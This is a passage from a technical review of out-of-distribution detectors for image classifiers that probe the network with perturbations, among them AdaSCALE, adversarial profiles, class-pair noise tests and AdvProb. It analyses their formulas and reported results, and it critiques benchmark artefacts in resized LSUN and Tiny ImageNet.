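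SCALE uses the same percentile for every image. AdaSCALE chooses it for each image, so that images that seem familiar get a larger factor and a higher score:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and pick the 5% of pixel values with the smallest gradients, which affect the prediction least.
2. Move those values by 0.5 in the direction of their gradients and leave the rest alone. This is a far bigger change than ODIN's, but to far fewer values.
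3. Run the altered copy through the network, take the 1% of features that were strongest for the original image, and add up how much each has changed. Regmi calls this sum $Q$.
4. Compute $Q' = 10\,Q + C_o$, where $C_o$ is the sum of the altered copy's activations over the 5% of features that were strongest for the original image.
5. Find the share of in-distribution validation images with a $Q'$ no larger than this one. The larger the share, the lower the percentile.

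The premise is that the strongest feature activations shift more easily for novel images than for familiar ones, because they are more accidental. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, $Q$ was larger on average for every OOD set that Regmi tested than for in-distribution images. For that network, the percentile varies only between 80 and 85, and ten validation images are enough to set the scale.

The term $C_o$ is odd because it tends to be larger for familiar images and so works against $Q$. Regmi includes it to stop extreme values of $Q$ from dominating. In the worked example meant to justify this, a high $Q$ produces a large factor, but in AdaSCALE's formula a high $Q$ produces a small one. Adding the term still improved the measured results, lowering far-OOD FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.1% on average over eight networks.

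The main results come from those eight networks, all trained on ImageNet. AdaSCALE had an average near-OOD FPR95 of 61.2% and an AUROC of 80.5%, against 71.9% and 73.9% for OptFS, the competing method that had generalised best across networks. For far-OOD images the figures were 30.1% and 92.7%, against 38.3% and 89.7%. The abstract gives the improvements in FPR95 as 14.94% and 21.67%, but these are relative reductions, equivalent to about 11 and 8 percentage points. On Swin-B, a transformer network, AdaSCALE did worse than a method that clips unusually strong features, with a far-OOD FPR95 of 47.8% against 39.0%. Regmi's near-OOD images include ImageNet-O, which OpenOOD's do not, so these figures can't be compared with Chen and colleagues'.

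How much of this comes from the perturbation? Regmi's tests on the ResNet-50 allow an estimate. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| What the detector changes in the image | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, fixed percentile (SCALE) | 67.8 | 21.4 |
| Nothing, percentile set from the original image's strongest features | 65.1 | 19.8 |
| The 5% of values with the least influence (AdaSCALE) | 59.0 | 17.8 |
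| A random 5% of values | 60.0 | 18.1 |
| The 5% of values with the most influence | 67.3 | 21.2 |
| All values | 67.4 | 22.9 |

Adapting the percentile without perturbing the image accounts for part of AdaSCALE's improvement. The perturbation adds about six points for near-OOD images and two for far-OOD ones, but only if it avoids the pixels that matter most to the prediction. Perturbing the whole image, as ODIN and PRO do, removes nearly all of this benefit. Random pixels work almost as well as those chosen with the gradient, and they reduce AdaSCALE's running time from 2.9 to 1.6 times that of SCALE. So although AdaSCALE derives from ODIN, its perturbation is barely adversarial and is closer to a test of how well the features withstand small changes largely irrelevant to the prediction.

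The feature shift is a poor detector by itself. Used directly as a score, $Q$ had an FPR95 of 79.8% on near-OOD images and 84.0% on far-OOD images, compared with 53.2% for MSP on far-OOD images. The shift is useful because it adds information that the logits and the unperturbed features lack.

Regmi also tested AdaSCALE on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The training changed the detector's performance only slightly. Near-OOD FPR95 was 60.2% or 60.7%, depending on the strength of the training, compared with 59.0% on the standard network, while AUROC rose from 79.0% to about 80.8%. The feature shift remained larger for OOD images than for in-distribution images.

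AdaSCALE has only a small advantage over simple scores on CIFAR. For the CIFAR-10 networks, near-OOD FPR95 was 43.1% with AdaSCALE and 43.2% with MSP. For the CIFAR-100 networks, MSP was slightly better, at 55.6% against 57.3%. PRO shows roughly the opposite pattern, doing best on CIFAR-10 and less well on ImageNet.

Comparisons in papers proposing rival methods show the same pattern. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detector based on the strongest activations and their variance, reports an FPR95 of 15.0% on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, against 40.0% for AdaSCALE, but AdaSCALE was 4.5 points better on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. *Catalyst* (2026), another scaling method, beat AdaSCALE on CIFAR-100, with 39.5% against 58.4%, but was nearly level with it on ImageNet, with 16.5% against 16.9%. The two papers describe AdaSCALE in the same words, so they are probably not independent.

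## Stored perturbations for each pair of classes

ODIN, PRO and AdaSCALE compute a new perturbation for every test image, but a detector can also use perturbations computed in advance. *Adversarial Profiles* (Rajabi and Bobba, 2020; first presented at a 2019 workshop) computes and stores one perturbation for each ordered pair of classes. For a digit classifier, one stored perturbation changes the label of 0s to 8, and another changes it to 1. When the network labels a new image "0", the detector adds each of the nine perturbations stored for 0 and checks whether the label changes as it would for a real 0. An image of something else that the network mistakes for a 0 won't necessarily respond in the same way.

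### Making a profile

The stored perturbations for one source class form its adversarial profile. The perturbation $\delta_{ij}$ should make the classifier assign most images of source class $i$ to target class $j$, but few images of other classes. A perturbation that made the classifier label every image an 8 would give no information about whether the original image was a 0.

Rajabi and Bobba adapt an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that moves one image to a chosen class. For an image $x$ and target $j$, the attack solves

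$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert + c\,\ell_j(x+\delta), \qquad \ell_j(x) = \max\Bigl(\max_{k \ne j} z_k(x) - z_j(x),\ -\kappa\Bigr)$$

The penalty $\ell_j$ measures how far the target's logit trails the best of the others. It stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, so a larger lead brings no benefit. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters compared with size. The batch version looks for one perturbation that works on a whole batch $B$ of images from class $i$:

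$$\min_{\delta_{ij}}\ \lVert\delta_{ij}\rVert + c \sum_{x \in B} \ell_j(x+\delta_{ij})$$

If the perturbation had to move every image to the target, a few badly written 0s could make it very large. Rajabi and Bobba therefore accept a perturbation once it moves a chosen share $p$ of the images.

This objective has no term for the other classes, so the next step is to measure how each perturbation affects them. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of class $i$ images that $\delta_{ij}$ moves to class $j$, and $e_{ij}$ the share of images from other classes that it moves there. The difference, $p_{ij} - e_{ij}$, is the perturbation's weight in the score. In Rajabi and Bobba's experiment, the 0-to-8 perturbation moved 93% of 0s and 10% of other digits, so its weight was 0.83. The 5-to-4 perturbation moved 88.5% of 5s but also 71% of other digits, so its weight was 0.175.

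For an image that the network labels $i$, the score is the total weight of the perturbations that worked, divided by the total weight of the profile:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} (p_{ij} - e_{ij})\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(x+\delta_{ij}) = j\bigr]}{\sum_{j \ne i} (p_{ij} - e_{ij})}$$

Here $F$ gives the predicted label, and the bracket is 1 if the perturbed image is labelled $j$ and 0 otherwise. The paper's formulas have $F(x)$ in place of $F(x+\delta_{ij})$. This must be a slip, because an unmodified image labelled $i$ never has the label $j$, so every score would be zero.

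In an invented example, a profile has three perturbations with weights of 0.83, 0.60 and 0.175, which total 1.605. A familiar image responds to the first two and scores 1.43/1.605, or 0.89. A novel image responds only to the third and scores 0.175/1.605, or 0.11. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.33. The weights widen the gap because the third perturbation moves almost any input and so has a low weight.

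Rajabi and Bobba set the threshold using in-distribution images alone, so the detector, unlike the original ODIN, needs no OOD examples.

Images that an attacker has altered need an extra check. Suppose the attacker has given a 3 features that make the network label it 0. The profile for 0 may then work on the image almost as well as on a real 0. But most of the image is still a 3, so the perturbations stored for 3 may also work on it, although they shouldn't work on a real 0. The image's original class is unknown to the detector, so Rajabi and Bobba also apply the profiles of $K$ other classes.

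### One test on handwritten digits

Rajabi and Bobba tested the method on an MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy, using 100 images from each out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. The method caught 92% to 97% of the OOD images, depending on the dataset, and 59% to 65% of the adversarial examples.

The first range is promising but hard to interpret, because the paper does not report how many clean digits the detector rejected. A detector that rejected everything would catch 100% of OOD images. Without the rejection rate on clean digits, readers cannot calculate FPR95 or AUROC, or compare the detector with MSP. Rajabi and Bobba also did not run a rival detector on the same images. The samples are small too. With 100 images, an observed rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate between about 85% and 96%, so the differences between the outside datasets may be due to chance.

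MNIST is also about the easiest image dataset in common use, and Rajabi and Bobba call their evaluation initial. *Two Sides of a Coin*, a dissertation from Oregon State University, later proposed profiles again for detecting OOD examples. It proposed a different method for resisting adversarial examples, a network with an extra class trained on a limited set of OOD images. Published tests of profiles on harder images are hard to find. The best available evidence comes from research on attacks, where several groups have tried to make one perturbation work on many images.

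### Why one perturbation can work on many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single perturbation can change a network's label for most natural images, so a perturbation can be stored and reused. This is not obvious, because the perturbations in the previous section depend on the gradient at one image, and the gradient differs between images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that takes the image across a decision boundary, then shrinks the total to the permitted size if necessary. On six ImageNet networks, changes of at most 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale altered the labels of 78% to 94% of new images.

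Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues propose that a perturbation that pushes one image across a boundary tends to push others across too, because the boundaries near different images have similar orientations. The shortest path from an image to the nearest boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction shows how the boundary is oriented there. They collected these directions for many images and found that most lay close to a low-dimensional space. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 most important dimensions changed the labels of 38% of new images, whereas an ordinary random perturbation of the same size changed 10%.

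The idea is simplest in a linear classifier, where $z_k = v_k \cdot x + b_k$ for a fixed weight vector $v_k$ and constant $b_k$. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes $z_j - z_i$ by $(v_j - v_i) \cdot \delta$, which does not depend on $x$. The same perturbation therefore shifts the comparison between 0 and 8 by the same amount for every image, and a large enough shift turns every 0 into an 8. Real networks are not linear, but their boundaries may be close to flat. *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of digits in an MNIST network. The fit was very good in 38 of 81 cases, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9.

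Gupta and colleagues used this to compute one perturbation per class directly from the network's weights. They removed the activation functions, which left a linear network, and pushed inputs away from the source class towards the average of all the others. A comparison with perturbations computed separately for each image shows how much less effective a shared direction is. The figures are the percentages of images whose label changed.

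| Perturbation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each image, towards the nearest class | 97.5 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Computed for each image, towards the average of the other classes | 81.5 | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| One per class, towards the average of the other classes | 87.5 | 51.8 | 46.0 |

The second row uses a direction tailored to the image, while the third uses a shared one. Switching to the shared direction does not lower the success rate on MNIST, but lowers it by 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 50 points on ImageNet. MNIST therefore seems unusually favourable for stored perturbations. Success rates also vary widely between classes. On VGG-16, the perturbation changed fewer than 20% of labels in 77 ImageNet classes and more than 80% in 37 others. A profile for one of those 77 classes would have little to measure. However, this method uses no training images,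 and a search over real images can find better shared directions.

Adversarial training removes much of what a profile relies on. None of the 81 boundaries in Gupta and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network was close to flat. When they repeated the test with random perturbations from five shared dimensions, the perturbations changed 36% of labels on the standard network and 1.7% on the adversarially trained one. A developer with an adversarially trained network would probably need larger stored perturbations, if useful ones exist at all.

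### Why perturbations leak into other classes

A perturbation made for one class often works on others too, and the linear classifier again shows why. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the most efficient perturbation for turning class $i$ into class $j$ is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v_j - v_i)$, which raises the logit of $j$ and lowers the logit of $i$. If the weight vectors of different classes are unrelated and similar in size, each effect accounts for about half of the shift. Suppose a perturbation made to turn 0 into 8 shifts the difference between their logits by 10. Lowering the logit for 0 makes little difference to an image of a 3, but raising the logit for 8 affects every image and gives 8 a gain of about 5 over a typical third digit. Any 3 that led 8 by less than 5 is then at risk of being classified as an 8.

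Experiments on deep networks are consistent with this. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, computed targeted perturbations that work on many images and found recognisable parts of the target class in them, such as the heads of birds and cats. These perturbations still had some effect when shifted horizontally or vertically. Perturbations made for a single image contained no such shapes and were no more effective than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels. A shared perturbation apparently works by adding features of the target class to the image, which it can do whatever the image shows.

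By one measure, a perturbation made for images of a single source class contains much the same information as a universal one, which is made for images of all classes. Park and colleagues added perturbations to images, relabelled each image with the perturbation's target class, and trained new networks on the result. The networks could learn about the real classes only from the perturbations. With ten classes, their accuracy on ordinary images was 74.5% when each perturbation was made for one image, 23.2% when it was made for images of all classes, and 23.9% when it was made for images of one class.

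Perturbations also move images into some target classes more easily than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation moved most images into a few "dominant labels". They suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The 5-to-4 perturbation in *Adversarial Profiles*, which turned 71% of other digits into 4s, may be an example. If so, perturbations aimed at such a class will tend to have low weights, whatever their source class.

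Direct measurements confirm that perturbations made for some classes also greatly reduce accuracy on others. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, made a perturbation to cause errors in five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. When they computed it from images of those five classes only, accuracy dropped by 63 points on them and by 54 points on the other 95. Adding a second loss term to limit its effect on other classes reduced the drops to 49 points on the five classes and 17 points on the rest. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, also note that perturbations made for one class remain very effective against the others.

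### What profiles might achieve on harder images

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied almost exactly the kind of perturbation that a profile needs. They wanted an attack that moves one source class to one target class without raising suspicion by disturbing the others. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{nt}$$

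The first term is low when the classifier labels perturbed source images as the target class, and the second is low when perturbed images of other classes keep their labels. Half of each training batch comes from the source class and half from the others. The perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 15 on the 0–255 scale.

Without the second term, the perturbation moved nearly all source images to the target, but it also moved 98.7% of images from other classes on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 perturbations would have had weights of almost zero in a profile. Rajabi and Bobba's perturbations might move fewer images from other classes, because their method minimises the size of the change, while Benz and colleagues' algorithm rescales it to the full permitted size. Still, the result suggests that for natural photographs the batch objective may need a term for other classes.

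With the second term, Benz and colleagues moved about 80% of images from the source class and 22% of images from other classes on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten pairs of classes. On ImageNet, the averages were about 75% and 16%. These rates give weights of 0.58 and 0.59, which fall between the weights in the two MNIST examples. The method worked best on German traffic signs, perhaps because signs of the same type look nearly identical. One perturbation moved every image of its source sign and only 1% to 2% of the others.

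The weight depends strongly on $\alpha$. The table shows the rates, in percent, from one set of experiments, and the weight that a profile would assign.

| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10: source / others | Weight | ImageNet: source / others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0 / 68.4 | 0.30 | 98.0 / 60.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 90.1 / 37.8 | 0.52 | 94.0 / 31.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 84.6 / 28.0 | 0.57 | 94.0 / 21.4 | 0.73 |
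| 2 | 70.8 / 15.3 | 0.56 | 90.0 / 9.0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 29.4 / 5.1 | 0.24 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet column is optimistic, since the average success rate at $\alpha = 1$ was about 75%, not 94%. Someone building a profile could search for the $\alpha$ with the highest weight without using any OOD data, but they would need many labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation moved 46.7% of source images and 18.4% of others with 50 training images per class, and 83.2% and 27.8% with 1,000 per class.

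Weights of this size could be enough because a profile combines many probes. Suppose each of nine perturbations moves a familiar CIFAR-10 image with 80% probability and an image from another class with 22% probability, and the outcomes are independent. A rule that accepts an image if at least five perturbations move it would then accept 98% of familiar images and 3% of the others. The true separation would be worse because the outcomes are not independent. For example, all nine perturbations may fail to move an image that the network classifies very confidently.

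The more serious problem is that the 22% applies to images from other known classes, while a detector has to reject images that belong to no known class. The network also labels most images from other known classes correctly, but the detector applies the profile for class $i$ only to images that the network has labelled $i$. An OOD image that reaches this stage already resembles class $i$ to the network, so it will probably respond to the profile more often than $e_{ij}$ suggests, especially if it is near-OOD. Rajabi and Bobba's detection rates show that this was manageable for their outside datasets on MNIST, but there is no comparable measurement for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown images from CIFAR-100.

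### The number of stored perturbations

A complete set of profiles for $C$ classes contains $C(C-1)$ perturbations, each as large as an input image.

| Dataset | Classes | Perturbations | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 90 | 71 thousand |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 9,900 | 30 million |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 999,000 | 150 billion |

The last figure is about 6,000 times the number of weights in a ResNet-50. Computing the perturbations is an even bigger obstacle. Benz and colleagues use 500 update steps for each one, which would total about 500 million steps for ImageNet. Measuring the weights also takes data. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, an estimated success rate of 75% has a standard error of about six percentage points.

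However, the score does not require a perturbation for every target. Nine well-chosen targets for each ImageNet class would need 9,000 perturbations, fewer than a full set for CIFAR-100. Attack research has found source classes that are hard to perturb and dominant target classes, which suggests that the choice of targets would matter. A developer could also avoid storing perturbations by computing targeted ones for each input, but this would require more computation at run time.

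### A class-pair test that uses random noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also build a separate reference for each pair of classes, but they use random noise as the probe. Their aim is to detect images that an attacker has altered. For an image with the predicted class $y$ and another class $z$, they measure how much noise $\eta$ changes the difference between the two logits:

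$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \bigl[z_z(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\bigr] - \bigl[z_z(x) - z_y(x)\bigr]$$

A positive value means that noise has moved the image towards class $z$. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the same shift can be normal for one pair and suspicious for another. Roth and colleagues therefore compute the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ of the shift on clean training images of class $y$, and standardise:

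$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right]$$

The detector flags an image if this average exceeds a threshold for at least one class $z$. Each pair of classes has its own threshold, set to limit false alarms on clean images to a chosen rate, such as 1%.

Suppose that on clean photographs of cats, noise raises the "dog" logit relative to "cat" by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For "truck", the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. If noise raises both logits relative to "cat" by 1.1 on a new image that the classifier labels "cat", the standardised shifts are 1.2 for "dog" and 5.0 for "truck". The shift for "dog" is unremarkable, but the shift for "truck" suggests that someone has altered an image of a truck.

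The test works because random noise partly undoes ordinary adversarial perturbations. Roth and colleagues found that an altered image tends to sit in a narrow, cone-shaped region surrounded by its original class. Adding noise moves the logits back towards that class, although usually not far enough to restore the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of images altered with PGD on the best network and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6% and wrongly flagged at most 1.9%. Attacks designed to defeat the test later evaded it, as *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describe.

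This approach avoids the storage problem because each pair of classes needs only a mean, a standard deviation and a threshold. For ImageNet, that is about 3 million numbers instead of 150 billion. One noisy copy of an image provides the logits for all classes, so the number of copies need not grow with the number of classes. The detector also needs no gradients.

Roth and colleagues did not test OOD images, for which their result may not hold. An adversarially altered image of a truck has a true class among the known ones, and noise moves its logits back towards that class. A handwritten digit shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier has no such class, so its logits may not shift consistently towards any one class. They could still shift by unusual amounts, but a detector would have to look for any abnormal shift, including unusually small ones, which the one-sided threshold ignores.

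## Several targeted perturbations for each input, read by a second classifier

Adversarial profiles apply several perturbations to each image, but the developer has to compute them in advance for whole classes. A detector could instead compute several perturbations for each image it receives and pass the frozen classifier's responses to a second classifier, which has learned from examples how the first responds to novel images. *AdvProb* (Bergna and Thomas, 2025) does this with six perturbations per image. The manuscript carries a NeurIPS 2025 submission notice, and Bergna's website lists it without a conference or journal. Parts of it are still rough, with broken table references and at least one wrong average.

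### The six probes

Each probe is a single FGSM step. If $S_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ and $y_2$ is the second most probable class, the step that raises the runner-up is

$$\tilde{x}_4 = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x S_{y_2}(x)\bigr)$$

The probes are:

1. Raise the probability of the predicted class.
2. Lower the probability of the runner-up.
3. Lower the probability of the least likely class.
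4. Raise the probability of the runner-up.
5. Raise the probability of the least likely class.
6. Move the features towards the average feature vector of the predicted class, by raising the cosine of the angle between the two.

Probe 1 is ODIN's step, because a probability and its logarithm increase in the same direction. The probes overlap somewhat when two classes share almost all the probability. One class then gains what the other loses, so $\nabla_x S_{y_2} \approx -\nabla_x S_{\hat y}$. Probes 1 and 2 therefore change the image in nearly the same way, and probe 4 does nearly the opposite.

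For each of the six copies, the detector records the probability of the class that the network predicted for the original image. It adds the original probability and two yes/no values, which show whether the predicted class stayed the same under probes 4 and 5. The text of *AdvProb* describes these nine values, but the printed vector has ten entries because it also includes the original image's similarity to the class average, and the pseudocode has eight because it leaves out the original probability. Anyone reproducing the detector would have to guess which version produced the results.

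XGBoost, a widely used program that builds classifiers from decision trees, turns these values into a score. Each tree applies a few threshold tests in sequence and outputs a number. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, then sums their outputs and converts the total into a probability.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a photograph of a fox, which belongs to none of its classes. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.80, ranks "cat" second and ranks "ship" last. A photograph of a dog gets the same probability and ranking. The table gives invented values for the probability of "dog".

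| Copy | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1. Raise "dog" | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 2. Lower "cat" | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 3. Lower "ship" | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 4. Raise "cat" | 0.38, label now "cat" | 0.70 |
| 5. Raise "ship" | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 6. Move features towards the average dog | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Suppose also that XGBoost has built two trees with one test each. The first adds 0.9 if the value after probe 4 is at least 0.6, and otherwise subtracts 1.2. The second adds 0.8 if the value after probe 5 is at least 0.7, and otherwise subtracts 0.5. The fox's total is −1.7, which the logistic function converts to a 15% probability of being in-distribution, since $1/(1+e^{1.7}) = 0.15$. The dog's total is +1.7, or 85%, even though MSP gives both images the same score.

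Bergna and Thomas expect perturbations to affect familiar images less than novel ones, because familiar images lie in stable regions of feature space. Their measurements on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet only partly support this. Probes 4 and 5 changed the labels of OOD images far more often than those of CIFAR-10 images, but probes 1 to 3 shifted confidence more on CIFAR-10 images than on OOD images, as Liang and colleagues had found for ODIN. This inconsistency does not matter much, because XGBoost learns the direction of each difference from its training examples.

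### Results and ablations

Bergna and Thomas tested a DenseNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They chose $\varepsilon$ with the procedure from *Generalized ODIN*, which uses only in-distribution images. They trained XGBoost with iSUN, a set of 8,925 scene photographs, as the OOD examples. The five test sets were SVHN (house numbers) and the cropped and resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent, averaged over these sets.

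| Network | MSP | Probe 1 alone | AdvProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.3 / 21.1 | 95.9 / 17.1 | 96.3 / 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.4 / 22.3 | 86.7 / 69.9 | 97.0 / 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.2 / 62.3 | 82.1 / 56.4 | 86.2 / 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 81.9 / 50.4 | 89.0 / 39.8 | 93.0 / 27.3 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from OpenOOD, the single step makes detection much worse, much as Chen and colleagues found when they ran ODIN on that platform. AdvProb includes the same step and still reaches 97.0%. This is an advantage of a second classifier, because if a rise in confidence indicates novelty on one network and familiarity on another, XGBoost can learn either rule.

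AdvProb did better on average, but not in every case. Across the 20 combinations of network and test set, its AUROC was higher than MSP's in 18 and higher than the single step's in 16, although the manuscript gives the second figure as 18.

In the ablation, AUROC rose and FPR95 fell as Bergna and Thomas added probes one by one, and the full set of six gave the best results. The table shows how much the first few values contribute on resized LSUN, giving AUROC, then FPR95, for the two CIFAR-10 networks.

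| Values used | ResNet-18 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 93.9 / 18.8 | 95.5 / 14.6 |
| Confidence after probe 1 | 91.2 / 54.2 | 98.7 / 7.0 |
| Both | 95.9 / 18.6 | 99.1 / 4.2 |
| All eight | 98.5 / 7.3 | 99.3 / 3.2 |

On the DenseNet, the original confidence and ODIN's step together perform almost as well as the full set. The other probes help more on the ResNet-18, but the eight values are still largely redundant there, since leaving out any one of them lowered AUROC by at most about 0.2 points.

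Bergna and Thomas also varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.01. The single step worked best near 0.0015 and got sharply worse on either side, while AdvProb did well over the whole range. Some of this stability comes from the original confidence, which doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ and which XGBoost can still use when the probes become uninformative.

The extra perturbations slow detection. On a consumer graphics card, a prediction with the ResNet-18 took 0.13 milliseconds per image, one perturbation took 0.66, and AdvProb with eight perturbations took 4.12, about 31 times as long as the prediction. Bergna and Thomas acknowledge that this limits real-time use.

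### What XGBoost may have learned from iSUN

MSP needs no OOD images, whereas XGBoost trains on thousands of real ones. A fairer test, which *AdvProb* does not include, would train a second XGBoost classifier on the same images, using only what the frozen network computes from each unmodified image, such as all the logits and the distance to the class average. The difference in performance between the two XGBoost classifiers would measure what the probes add.

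The choice of images is also a problem. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warn that the outliers available during training may differ from those that appear in use. They propose a test with three datasets: familiar images, outliers for training the detector, and different outliers for testing it. AdvProb's experiment has this form, but its training outliers share a processing step with two of its test sets. For their ODIN experiments, Liang and colleagues shrank the images of three existing collections, iSUN, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, to 32 × 32 pixels. Other papers, including *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), reused the shrunken files.

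The shrinking went wrong. *CSI* (2020), which proposes a way to train detectors, reports artificial noise in resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet and demonstrates it with a score that uses no neural network. The score adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the total with the average for CIFAR-10:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad s(x) = \Bigl|\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Bigr|$$

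Here $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the training images. This had an AUROC of 95.7% on resized LSUN, slightly better than MSP with either of Bergna and Thomas's CIFAR-10 networks, and 90.5% on resized ImageNet. On correctly resized versions, the AUROC dropped to 44.1% and 52.8%, which is roughly chance. A likely cause of the difference is nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest without averaging. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) says LSUN images shrunk this way are the closest match to the resized LSUN benchmark, and reports that existing detectors had unusually low false-positive rates on them.

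In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) modelled the pixel values of CIFAR-10 with a mixture of three normal distributions per colour channel and flagged images with improbable values. Average precision (roughly the share of flagged images that are OOD, averaged over thresholds) was 99.2% for iSUN, 99.8% for resized LSUN, 99.0% for resized Tiny ImageNet and 96.8% for cropped Tiny ImageNet, but only 58.1% for cropped LSUN. So iSUN differs from CIFAR-10 in ways unrelated to what the photographs show, and two of AdvProb's test sets very probably differ in the same way.

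If XGBoost learned how the network responds to badly resized images, AdvProb should do best on the resized test sets. The next table gives AdvProb's average gain in AUROC over MSP, in percentage points, calculated from Bergna and Thomas's results for the four networks.

| Test set | Probe 1 alone | AdvProb |
|---|---|---|
| Resized LSUN | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Resized Tiny ImageNet | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Cropped Tiny ImageNet | 1.4 | 7.7 |
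| House numbers | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Cropped LSUN | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The pattern of results is consistent with this. Shared subject matter can't explain it, because cropped LSUN shows scenes, as iSUN does, and AdvProb gained least there. The faulty shrinking to 32 × 32 pixels can't explain all of it either, because the pattern includes cropped Tiny ImageNet, which Liang and colleagues made by cutting out patches of that size instead. But simple pixel statistics also detect that set easily. On house numbers and cropped LSUN, the six probes and the second classifier improved on ODIN's single step by less than one point on average. On cropped LSUN with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, they did much worse, with an AUROC of 72.9% against ODIN's 84.7%. Bergna and Thomas seem to have suspected the cause, since they left a note in the manuscript asking whether iSUN is to blame for such cases.

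Ahmed and Courville also point out that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that judged images by content alone would accept many of these animals as in-distribution. AdvProb still had an AUROC of 98.3% on the resized version of Tiny ImageNet with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, which is a reason to suspect that it relies on something besides content.

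Correctly resized images would probably lower AdvProb's results. In *CSI*'s tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC with MSP fell from 90.7% to 87.5% when the corrected LSUN replaced the faulty one, and a detector based on recognising rotated images fell from 89.2% to 77.7%. Neither was trained on images with the artefacts, so a detector that was might lose more.

### Adding the probes to ODIN and Mahalanobis

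Bergna and Thomas also replace the softmax probability with ODIN's temperature-scaled probability or the Mahalanobis score, and again train XGBoost on the responses. With ODIN, they report average AUROC gains of up to 13.8 points, but an arithmetic error inflates the largest gain. The manuscript gives ODIN's average on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 as 83.2%, but the five results average 90.1%, so the gain is 6.9 points.

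The addition sometimes makes ODIN worse. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, AUROC fell from 91.1% to 84.1% on cropped LSUN and from 88.2% to 84.6% on house numbers. ODIN's score should be among the values that XGBoost receives, so XGBoost could have matched ODIN by using that score alone. It evidently learned a rule that separates CIFAR-100 from iSUN well but generalizes poorly to these two sets.

With Mahalanobis, average AUROC on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet rises from 68.9% to 99.0%, but about half of this gain could be had without extra probes. The baseline's AUROC on house numbers was 12.6%, far below chance, because it usually ranked them as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs. Reversing the sign of the score on that set would raise its AUROC to 87.4% and the five-set average to 83.9%. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn this reversal, or learn to treat both unusually high and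 unusually low scores as suspicious, which a fixed threshold cannot do.

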